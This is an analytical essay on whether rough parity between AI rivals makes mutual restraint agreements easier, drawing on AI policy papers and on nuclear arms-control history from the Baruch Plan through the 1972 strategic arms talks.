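# Does rough parity in AI capability make mutual restraint agreements easier?

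## Parity, restraint and the reasons they might be linked

Companies and countries, above all the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many of the people building it want the option to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole field.

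A mutual restraint agreement is a bargain in which each rival gives up some development or deployment on condition that the others do too. Rival powers have struck such bargains before, including over warships and nuclear weapons. Whether they can do so over AI may depend on the gap between the leader and the next rival, which is usually measured in months of progress. Some argue that a narrow gap makes agreement easier because no rival can count on winning. They usually cite the strategic arms limitation agreements of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear missiles. Others argue that close rivals will not risk slowing down, while a clear leader has the time and leverage to bring about restraint.

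Rough parity means no rival is far enough ahead to expect to win outright. But rivals can be level in one respect and far apart in another, and arguments about restraint draw on at least four kinds of parity.

### Parity in what?

Public discussion mostly concerns parity in capability, or how well each side's best models perform. Parity in inputs concerns the chips, data centers, electricity and researchers each side can build with. The difference matters a good deal for an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the main scenario, the follower has less computing power and owes 81 percent of its initial progress to diffusion, the spread of methods the leader has already worked out. The follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. A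 follower with the leader's computing power, advancing by its own research alone, closes the same gap in 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative scenario inputs and outputs, not measurements, but they show how the same capability gap can leave very different amounts of time to respond.

Two states have parity in vulnerability when each can do the other unacceptable harm, even if one is ahead in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI matching humans across most valuable tasks would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power with a strike, or defend perfectly against one. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could fall well behind in AI and remain as dangerous to attack as before, so winning the race would be worth less than many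 people suppose.

Finally, each side's estimate of its own chance of winning matters. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. If two governments have equally good models but each gives itself a 70 percent chance of finishing first, neither will bargain like a party that expects a tie.

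### Pauses, ceilings and shared standards

Restraint can take three main forms. One is a pause, an agreement to stop an activity for a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a global halt before AI far exceeds human abilities, and predicts that every party will want assurance that the others are running no secret projects. Verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply, is meant to provide that assurance. A pause on capability research preserves the capability gap as it stood on the day of signing, but other things can still change. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding computing power throughout, so a secret program that starts late in the pause advances faster than one that starts early.

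A ceiling is an agreed upper limit on a number or a capability, such as the number of missiles, the computing power used to train a model, or the speed of progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask governments to consider several policies, including a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. An equal ceiling set above both parties' present levels lets the laggard catch up while the leader waits. A freeze keeps both at their present levels, which preserves the leader's advantage.

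A shared safety standard is a milder form of restraint. Each rival must meet the same requirements for testing, security or monitoring before it goes further, but is otherwise free to continue. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies which agree not to undercut one another on safety can still compete on research. Standards may also be easier to police than limits on AI itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control suits a technology whose civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart, since inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and firms enforce standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones.

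### The case that parity helps

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its r1 model in January 2025 was a reason for the United States to cooperate with China, although many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. The paper imagines a ten-mile footrace whose winner receives $50 million and whose loser is shot. A runner half a mile from the finish may reasonably run if the opponent still has ten miles to go. But if both runners are at the starting line, they would do better to call the race off. Being close together lowers the expected value of racing and makes ruin likely, which should weigh heavily with any risk-averse government.

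Goldstein and Salib also consider a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. They argue that the next step is worth least when the race is nearly tied, and that the rival can cancel it by spending the same amount.

The argument establishes that equally matched rivals should prefer no race to a race, but not that either will stop. Goldstein and Salib accept that a rival whose only options are winning and losing should race as fast as it can. For either to stop, a truce must be a real option, which in practice means that each side can see whether the other has stopped.

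Parity also makes the terms easier to accept. Gan assumes that a mutual pause leaves each country's strategic position intact, so both gain from lower risk and lower development costs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) rests on a similar assumption, that an agreement kept in good faith would preserve the present rough balance of power. A country that is behind has less reason to accept that balance. If the leader is on course for a decisive advantage, the laggard may have to rely on a promise that the leader will not abuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable, and finds this hardest when adversaries are confident that the advantage is coming and that the United States would use it against them.

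One to one is the most obvious ratio for an agreed limit, and equal rivals can adopt it by freezing at present levels. Neither government then has to explain at home why it accepted the smaller share, whereas unequal rivals have to haggle over what the ratio should be.

Equals can also punish each other for breaking an agreement. If one resumes development, the other can resume too and has a fair chance of keeping up, whereas a party that is far behind has little to threaten with. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is generally easier when parties deal with each other repeatedly, because the prospect of retaliation lowers the gain from cheating. They add that very rapid AI development would be more like a single round, with no later chance to retaliate.

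### The case that it hurts

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain from cooperation, little loss from cooperating when others don't, little advantage from exploiting others' restraint, and a large shared loss if everybody defects. They think cooperation is harder when the frontrunners are close. When two companies are level, each gains more by exploiting the other's caution, and both know it, so trust also falls.

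Goldstein and Salib claim that a step ahead is worth least near a tie, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the temptation to race is greatest when states are level. The disagreement is about how the payoff depends on the lead. If the payoff grows with the size of the lead, the first small step may bring little, but if most of the payoff goes to whoever arrives first, a small gain in speed matters most when the rivals are level. The paper uses a formula of the second kind. In its first example, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent, while a leader whose chance was already 95 percent gains less than four points by the same move.

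The danger is breakout: leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond. Gan observes that between countries of equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If being ahead were enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring could deter cheating. An agreement between equals can therefore work only if a country needs a long lead to benefit from breakout. In Gan's example, cooperation never starts if a six-month lead is enough to win, but can be sustained for about a year if winning takes a twelve-month lead. Parity in inputs also increases the monitoring needed. If a follower six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main scenario.

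A second difficulty is that caution takes time, and a developer with a close rival has none to spare. Askell and colleagues note that a larger gap gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. The leader in Gan's main scenario could pause for up to a year before the follower caught up. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *pause from behind losing heroically*, treats the length of a leader's pause as the number of months the leader will give up for a given reduction in the risk of AI takeover.

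Slack of this kind explains why a leader might be careful, but not why rivals would agree to restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wide gap can result in the leader pausing while the laggard keeps racing. Their formulas also imply that the further behind a laggard is, the more it must fear losing control of AI before it will join a pause. So a large lead may result in restraint by one side without an agreement between them.

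Close races may also have many competitors. Roussel and colleagues model two states and expect additional players to reduce the scope for a pause. The forum post considers laggards who stop first in the hope that the leader will follow. The conditions for this also become harder to meet as the number of competitors grows, because everyone behind the leader has to hold back. A tie between two governments is therefore a poor guide to a tie among half a dozen frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

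The parties may also misread the gap between them. Goldstein and Salib argued from the premise of a tie but doubted that r1 had created one, since OpenAI had already announced a stronger model. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, sees the main danger as a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and miscalculate. Roussel and colleagues, however, conjecture that uncertainty about relative standing would make a pause easier to sustain. Both could be right, since a government unsure of its position might be more willing to stop and also more likely to misread its rival's actions, but the two views imply opposite answers to whether rivals should reveal how far along they are.

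### How a small gap could become decisive

Developers that are nearly tied might still expect one of them to win if AI research becomes automated, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. Better systems would amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which would produce still better systems. This feedback would accelerate progress only if the workforce grew fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Chan and colleagues express this balance as a number, r, with acceleration when r is above 1, and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed the process, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A rival five weeks behind would then be missing about a year of progress at today's pace. However, the estimates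 come from limited data and stylized models. Limits on training data and on computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and long training runs could each slow progress, while diffusion could help the follower keep up. Despite this uncertainty, a developer that believes it will automate its research slightly earlier than its rival may expect to win from what looks like a tie, and the rival may expect to lose. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a modest military lead becoming decisive could push rivals toward preemptive action.

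### Questions to put to each case

Both sets of arguments are plausible in the abstract, so choosing between them depends largely on the record of actual bargains. That record is useful only if we ask the same questions about each attempt, including how large the gap was, what it was in, and whether both sides saw it. An agreement between nominally equal rivals is weak evidence that parity helps if one of them privately expected to pull ahead. Who proposed restraint also matters, because if leaders have as much leverage as is often claimed, their rivals should accept their proposals while the leaders are still ahead.

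It also matters what the parties limited and what they left out, because rivals may agree to limit the weapons in which they are level and keep racing in the rest. How each side checked the other matters too, since good verification may deserve credit that would otherwise go to parity. The last questions are how long the agreement lasted and whether it ended because the gap had changed, because somebody cheated, or for another reason.

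## Two attempts under American nuclear superiority: the Baruch Plan and the 1963 test ban

The United States twice sought nuclear restraint from the Soviet Union while clearly ahead. In 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union refused its plan to put atomic energy under international control. In 1963 it had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. The United States led both times, so the different outcomes must be partly due to what it asked the Soviet Union to give up.

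### A monopoly with few bombs

Only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had few of them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy, puts the arsenal at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. The Soviet Union had a large army in Europe, and the United States was rapidly bringing its own troops home. *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), gives this as the reason Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. A treaty on atomic weapons alone would have removed the American advantage without reducing the Soviet advantage in troops.

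Nobody knew how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American science during the war, expected it to last three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the US armed services, thought a great power would need five to seven years to build a bomb if it got specialized equipment from abroad, and 15 to 20 without it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

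Much like people who think a leader is best placed to bring about restraint, the Chiefs argued that American pre-eminence would fade, so the United States should press for international controls before other nations had the bomb. But in the same paper, they advised against hurrying and opposed sharing any specialized technology until satisfactory safeguards were in place, because each disclosure would help other countries catch up. Their estimates allowed for the American advantage to end soon, which would favor bargaining early, or to last 15 years, which would let the United States wait.

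Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to approach Moscow directly. In his September 1945 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he asked how long the country could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority" and warned of a secret arms race. According to OSTI, he suggested that the United States offer to stop all weapons work if the Soviets did the same, and perhaps impound its existing bombs if the two countries agreed to ban the weapon. The freeze would have been between a country with a handful of bombs and one with none. The US government took a proposal to the United Nations instead.

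### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented that proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. This would have made violations easier to spot. Any plant that produced bomb material outside the Authority's control would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out what a government intended to do with it.

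The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the purpose, in the State Department report on which Baruch drew, was a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have too great a head start. The United States was therefore offering to eventually replace its monopoly with something like parity in breakout capacity. This parity carried its own danger, because Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing needed several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great power able to veto the punishment in the UN Security Council.

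The difficulty was the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile and hand over its know-how only after the control system was working, but one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would learn a great deal in the early stages, give up little, and remain free to walk away. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same objection in 1946. He argued that the Soviets' only two bargaining chips were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their ore, and that Washington wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

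American officials were more guarded in private than Baruch had been in public. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record an August discussion between Baruch's team and senior officers. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had not definitely committed to destroying its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, estimated that the plan's stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief military adviser, had already urged Baruch to accept no limit on bomb production until inspectors had shown in tests that their methods worked and the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies.

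Under Groves's five-year timeline, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its own weapons program while the United States kept its bombs until at least 1951. The Soviet Union instead continued its program and had a bomb in three years.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch five days later with a plan that reversed the order and put disarmament first. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he proposed a treaty under which countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. The great powers would keep their veto. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that the plan included no inspections, which made it unacceptable to Truman, who refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm.

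Gromyko set out his objections more fully at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said the American plan was meant to secure a monopoly that could not last anyway. He also argued that designing a full system of control would take time even if the work went smoothly, so waiting for it would postpone the ban indefinitely.

Each government had reason to refuse the other's sequence, because it would have been left exposed if the agreement had collapsed halfway. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its only atomic weapons while nobody checked what Soviet laboratories were doing. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its mines and the state of its research, which it could not undo, while the United States still had atomic bombs. Destroying the bombs would not have made the two countries equal either, because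 American engineers would have kept the industrial know-how that the Joint Chiefs thought was the real secret.

The public dispute was mostly about the veto. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that punishment without a veto was the only major point of disagreement when the commission voted on December 30, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. By then Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority. But Wallace thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it cast a veto. The order of the steps was the more serious obstacle. The commission's report left it much as Baruch wanted, with the ban on weapons inside a single treaty on control. The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

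### Would any terms have been accepted?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure had several causes, each probably enough on its own. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgment, about forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The Americans were not looking for a compromise either. John Hancock of Baruch's delegation told the August meeting that the delegation had no intention of bargaining over the plan's basic principles. Groves wanted the talks to show the world that Russia had been given every chance, so that the Americans would have public support for whatever they did after a refusal.

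The evidence about Stalin is strong, though not conclusive. Gromyko's remark is a late recollection, and the Soviet position shifted during the talks. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The proposal may have been for show. A month earlier, a scientific adviser to his delegation had warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center essay cautions that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

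The United States never tried halting bomb production first to see how Stalin would respond. *Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012) describes a memorandum in which Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, analyzed whether to halt production at once. Wallace warned in a July 1946 letter, reproduced by History Matters, that continued production and the bomb tests at Bikini must make American talk of peace look like lip service. A halt might well have changed nothing in Moscow, but without one it is hard to tell how much Stalin objected to international control itself and how much to control under a continuing American monopoly.

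If no terms would have worked, the Baruch Plan's failure is weaker evidence than it first appears that a leader can't bring about restraint. Some of the causes Zaidi and Dafoe identify, such as Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors and the disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran, had little to do with the gap in weapons. Others came directly from it. Many American officials valued the monopoly as a source of diplomatic power and were confident of staying ahead in any arms race, while Stalin was determined to catch up. The American lead therefore made both governments less willing to agree, though removing it might not have been enough for a deal.

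The bomb also gave Washington less leverage than some had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting it to strengthen his negotiating position. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by December he had adopted a more cooperative policy because he realized the bomb was not helping him with the Soviets.

### The testing pause of 1958 to 1961

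By the late 1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, and people around the world worried about fallout from tests. Each country proposed a halt timed to follow its own tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending tests, just after finishing one series and shortly before the United States was due to begin its own. In August President Eisenhower offered a one-year suspension starting on October 31, by which time the American series would be over. The United States and Britain stopped on that date, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November.

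This moratorium was informal, with no treaty or inspectors, while negotiators in Geneva tried to write a permanent ban. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which was not a party, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Even so, the three original nuclear powers kept to the moratorium for almost three years.

At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on September 1. Over the next ten weeks or so it set off more than 50 explosions, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. It must have prepared this series during the pause. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

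The Soviet Union was behind when it broke out of the moratorium. The United States had tested more than twice as many devices as the Soviets by the time the pause began, so freezing both sides' knowledge favored the Americans. The United States also considered resuming tests. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a panel advising the US government recommended doing so if the Geneva talks did not make timely progress. In March 1962, President Kennedy said he would not offer another moratorium without inspection.

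### Seven inspections or three

By 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,200, according to later Western estimates. Both governments said they wanted to ban all tests, but they disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground ones.

Seismic instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records the bargaining that followed. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, compared with the 20 the United States suggested. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer, claiming that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Two months later it walked out of the three-power talks after 353 meetings.

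Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reopened the matter after the Cuban missile crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that he wrote to Kennedy on December 19, 1962, dropping his absolute opposition to inspections but allowing at most two or three a year. He believed an American negotiator had already told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but the Americans denied this. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, and neither side moved further.

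If 70 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would give a one-in-ten chance of finding a single hidden test, and three visits about one in 23. Good seismic data would improve both odds by helping inspectors choose where to look. Neither number of visits would guarantee detection, but under either, a country that tested repeatedly would run a growing risk of being caught.

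The American lead probably made inspection harder for the Soviet Union to accept. A country with few long-range missiles has more to fear from inspectors learning where they are, because its rival could hope to destroy them in a first strike. Secrecy was one of the two cards Wallace thought the Soviets held in 1946, and Khrushchev still had reason to keep it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a general trade-off between transparency and security, in which monitoring thorough enough to reassure one party may expose the other to attack. This trade-off is likely to be worse for the weaker party.

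The two sides got around the problem by narrowing the ban. Explosions in the air, under water or in space give off radioactive debris, sound waves or radiation that a country can detect from a distance. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as others refrained. He could offer this without inspectors because any breach would be detectable from a distance. In July Khrushchev signaled that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. The Western powers had long favored such a ban as an alternative to a full one, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a history drawn from interviews with diplomats. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspection, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The negotiators reached agreement on July 25, after 12 days of talks in Moscow.

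The treaty was much weaker as a result. EBSCO notes that underground testing increased afterwards. The Nuclear Museum cites the State Department's view that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons, although it set a precedent for later arms control. The rivals had stopped the tests that were easiest to see and hardest to defend in public, but both could keep improving and building bombs.

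### What the Senate heard

The treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and many senators feared that it would help the Soviet Union catch up. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the Foreign Relations Committee in August 1963 that the treaty would instead slow Soviet progress and prolong American technological superiority. He argued that it would confine both countries to underground testing, which was more difficult and expensive, and in which the United States had much more experience.

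The American lead was less uniform than one might infer from McNamara's argument. The Joint Chiefs told the Senate that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs, in the tens of megatons, while the United States was ahead in smaller ones. They supported the treaty on four conditions: an active program of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting Soviet tests. The third condition was a response to the surprise of 1961, after which the United States took nearly eight months to restart its own atmospheric tests. The physicist Edward Teller opposed the treaty, arguing among other things that it would hamper work on missile defense. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 to 19.

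McNamara was trying to win over skeptical senators, so his testimony is better evidence of what would persuade them than of why Kennedy wanted the treaty. But it shows one way a lead can help. A government that is ahead can tell its hawks that stopping now will preserve the advantage. A government in an exact tie can promise only that neither side will gain, and one that is behind has to explain why it should stop before catching up.

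### Why Moscow signed

Khrushchev could read McNamara's testimony, but the Soviet Union still ratified the treaty. One reason is that he gave up little by doing so. The treaty did not limit the number of warheads or missiles, so he could narrow the gap by building more of them. His scientists had also just completed two years of heavy atmospheric testing, and they could continue testing underground without admitting foreign inspectors.

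He also had reasons unrelated to the balance between the two countries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation traces the renewed interest in a treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, after which Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed a ban in private letters. Khrushchev was also quarreling with China, whose delegation was in Moscow for talks that were breaking down as the Western negotiators arrived. China had not yet tested a bomb, and a treaty that made atmospheric tests disreputable would put it under pressure. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Both superpowers had an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small, whatever the gap between them.

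The warhead count also overstates how much the American lead would have helped in a nuclear war. During the missile crisis the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, yet Kennedy could not count on destroying every Soviet weapon before some reached American cities. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons with which to retaliate. By 1963 the two countries were much closer to parity in vulnerability, which gave the United States its own reason to want restraint. The test ban therefore gives some support to the view that parity helps, even though the two arsenals were very unequal.

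### When a lead obstructs and when it helps

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over the American lead itself. Accepting international control would have required the Soviet Union to stop trying to catch up, while an immediate ban would have required the United States to give up its advantage before it knew whether the Soviets would comply. Any agreement would have left one of them exposed for a time. A lead is likely to be an obstacle wherever restraint would require the side that is behind to stop catching up, and the obstacle is greater if the leader insists on keeping its advantage until the end of the process.

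The test ban avoided that transition. Neither government had to surrender a weapon, and each could detect violations with its own instruments. The American lead then helped the treaty in the Senate, and it may also have made compromise easier. Washington reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven, then dropped it once the two sides had set underground tests aside. The Soviet offer, when there was one, stayed at about three. A country that is well ahead risks less if it misjudges a concession. One treaty is too little evidence to tell how much of this flexibility came from the lead and how much from the shock of the Cuban missile crisis.

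The treaty is also poor evidence that a leading state can persuade a rival to accept lasting inferiority, since the Soviet Union remained free to close the gap in missiles. In 1964 the Soviets rejected an American proposal to freeze the number of strategic missiles, and they kept building until they caught up.

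## The strategic arms limitation agreements of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear missiles and the defenses against them. People who argue that parity makes restraint easier usually cite these agreements, because the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one in 1972, when it had caught up. By then, however, the United States had also stopped asking for inspectors, missile defense had begun to look expensive and ineffective, and both governments had new reasons to want better relations.

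### How the Soviet Union caught up

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union backed down before the much better armed United States. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history from the OSD Historical Office, the Soviet Union then began a concerted build-up of its strategic forces, especially land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Both countries also put ballistic missiles on submarines. The table gives rounded Western estimates of the launchers in service in the middle of each year.

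| Year | US land-based | Soviet land-based | US submarine | Soviet submarine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 290 | 75 | 145 | under 100 |
| 1964 | 830 | 190 | 415 | 110 |
| 1966 | 900 | 290 | 590 | 110 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 860 | 656 | 120 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,300 | 656 | 300 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,530 | 656 | 500 |

In 1964 the United States had about four missiles for every Soviet one. It finished its planned force of 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles in 1967, and after that it improved its missiles without adding more. The Soviet Union kept building and passed the United States in land-based missiles in about 1969 and in total missiles about a year later. The gap closed so quickly partly because the United States had stopped expanding its force. The table leaves out long-range bombers, and the United States still had about three times as many of those as the Soviet Union in 1972.

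### The freeze Moscow refused

In January 1964 Johnson asked the United States and the Soviet Union to explore "freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles". An internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), written at the request of Johnson's White House and since declassified, describes the Soviet response at that year's disarmament conference in Geneva. Soviet diplomats complained that the proposal left out shorter-range missiles and would allow the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet armed with nuclear weapons. In August the Americans explained how they wanted to verify the freeze, and the Soviets objected that the plan required too much inspection. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, hinted in private that some agreement might be possible without the inspections, but he made no counterproposal. The agency's historians concluded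 that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that preserved American superiority.

This is an American view of Soviet motives, but the Soviets' own proposals fit it. Andrei Gromyko, by now the foreign minister, wanted each country to destroy nearly all its missiles early in a process of general disarmament and keep only a small "nuclear umbrella" of perhaps fewer than 100. The United States refused because it would have given up its superiority and its foreign bases before any international peacekeeping machinery existed. It wanted to stop at present levels because it was ahead, and the Soviet Union wanted equal numbers because it was behind.

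American interest in restraint also depended partly on the American lead. Johnson offered to end the production of nuclear material for weapons when Soviet stocks were much smaller than American ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap would narrow after 1965, and that such a ban might then no longer benefit the United States.

### From Glassboro to the invasion of Czechoslovakia

The United States next approached the Soviet Union after Robert McNamara announced in November 1966 that the Soviets were deploying anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. In January 1967 Johnson wrote to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier. He warned that Soviet defenses would push the United States to build its own and to add offensive missiles, and that the Soviets would probably respond by building more, leaving neither country much safer.

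Kosygin agreed to exchange views, but Gromyko complained that the Americans were using talk of "stability" to preserve the existing strategic situation. In March the United States assured the Soviets that it was not trying to freeze an advantage for either side. It also offered to check compliance using only its own intelligence, without inspectors. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet government never answered.

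Gromyko had reason to be suspicious. Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, had just told his colleagues that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs, although the Soviets would be ahead in ABMs and medium-range missiles. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep American superiority, but McNamara doubted that anyone could say what superiority meant.

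Johnson and McNamara put the case to Kosygin in June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued that if one side built defenses, the other would build more missiles. According to American Foreign Relations, the argument infuriated Kosygin, who thought it irresponsible and immoral to give up defensive weapons in favor of offensive ones. He also saw no chance of disarmament while wars continued in Vietnam and the Middle East. In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a light ABM system against China, which had just tested a hydrogen bomb. In the same speech he claimed that the United States was superior in the explosive power it could deliver, but admitted that the Soviets could still inflict unacceptable damage on it.

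Johnson tried again in January and May 1968, while the two governments were completing the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. On June 27, three days after the US Senate rejected an attempt to delay the American ABM system, Gromyko told the Soviet parliament that his government was ready to exchange opinions on limiting strategic weapons. Johnson announced on July 1 that talks would follow. In *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a commentary for ABC that day, Downs (1968) said the Soviet general staff would never have approved the negotiations without parity.

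If parity made the Soviet generals willing to negotiate, it was enough for them to expect it soon. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union had about four-fifths as many ICBMs as the United States and less than a fifth as many submarine missiles, but it was building fast while the Americans had stopped. The Soviet Union could agree to talks without accepting inferiority, because any treaty was still some time away.

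The word "equal" remained sensitive in Washington. In that autumn's exchanges on principles for the talks, the Soviets wanted to state that limits should give both sides "equal security". The Pentagon wanted "equal" removed, in case it implied equal numbers of some weapons. Officials settled on a draft that said security should be "assured equally for both sides".

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia on August 20, 1968, delayed the talks. The two governments had been due to announce a summit the next day. In October Fisher urged an immediate start, warning that tests of multiple warheads or deployment of mobile missiles might ruin the talks if they waited for the next administration. Secretary of State Dean Rusk declined to pass this on to President Johnson. Johnson proposed a meeting after the November election, but the Soviets preferred to wait for his successor, Richard Nixon. Negotiators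 finally met in Helsinki in November 1969. The delay helped the Soviet Union, which kept adding land-based missiles. A freeze agreed in 1968 would probably have left the United States ahead in total missiles.

### A trade between missiles and missile defenses

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) lasted two and a half years. At first the two sides could not agree which weapons to count. The Soviets wanted to include any that could reach the other country's homeland, among them American aircraft based in Europe, while the Americans wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range. By the end of 1970 the Soviets, who had argued fiercely for missile defense at Glassboro, were proposing a treaty on ABMs alone, but Nixon insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes this link as his way of halting Soviet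 modernization while restricting ABMs on both sides.

In May 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union announced a compromise that paired a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) with some interim limits on offensive weapons. The United States had more advanced ABM technology and the Soviet Union was producing missiles faster, so each stood to slow the other where the other led. The bargain therefore did not require parity in either area.

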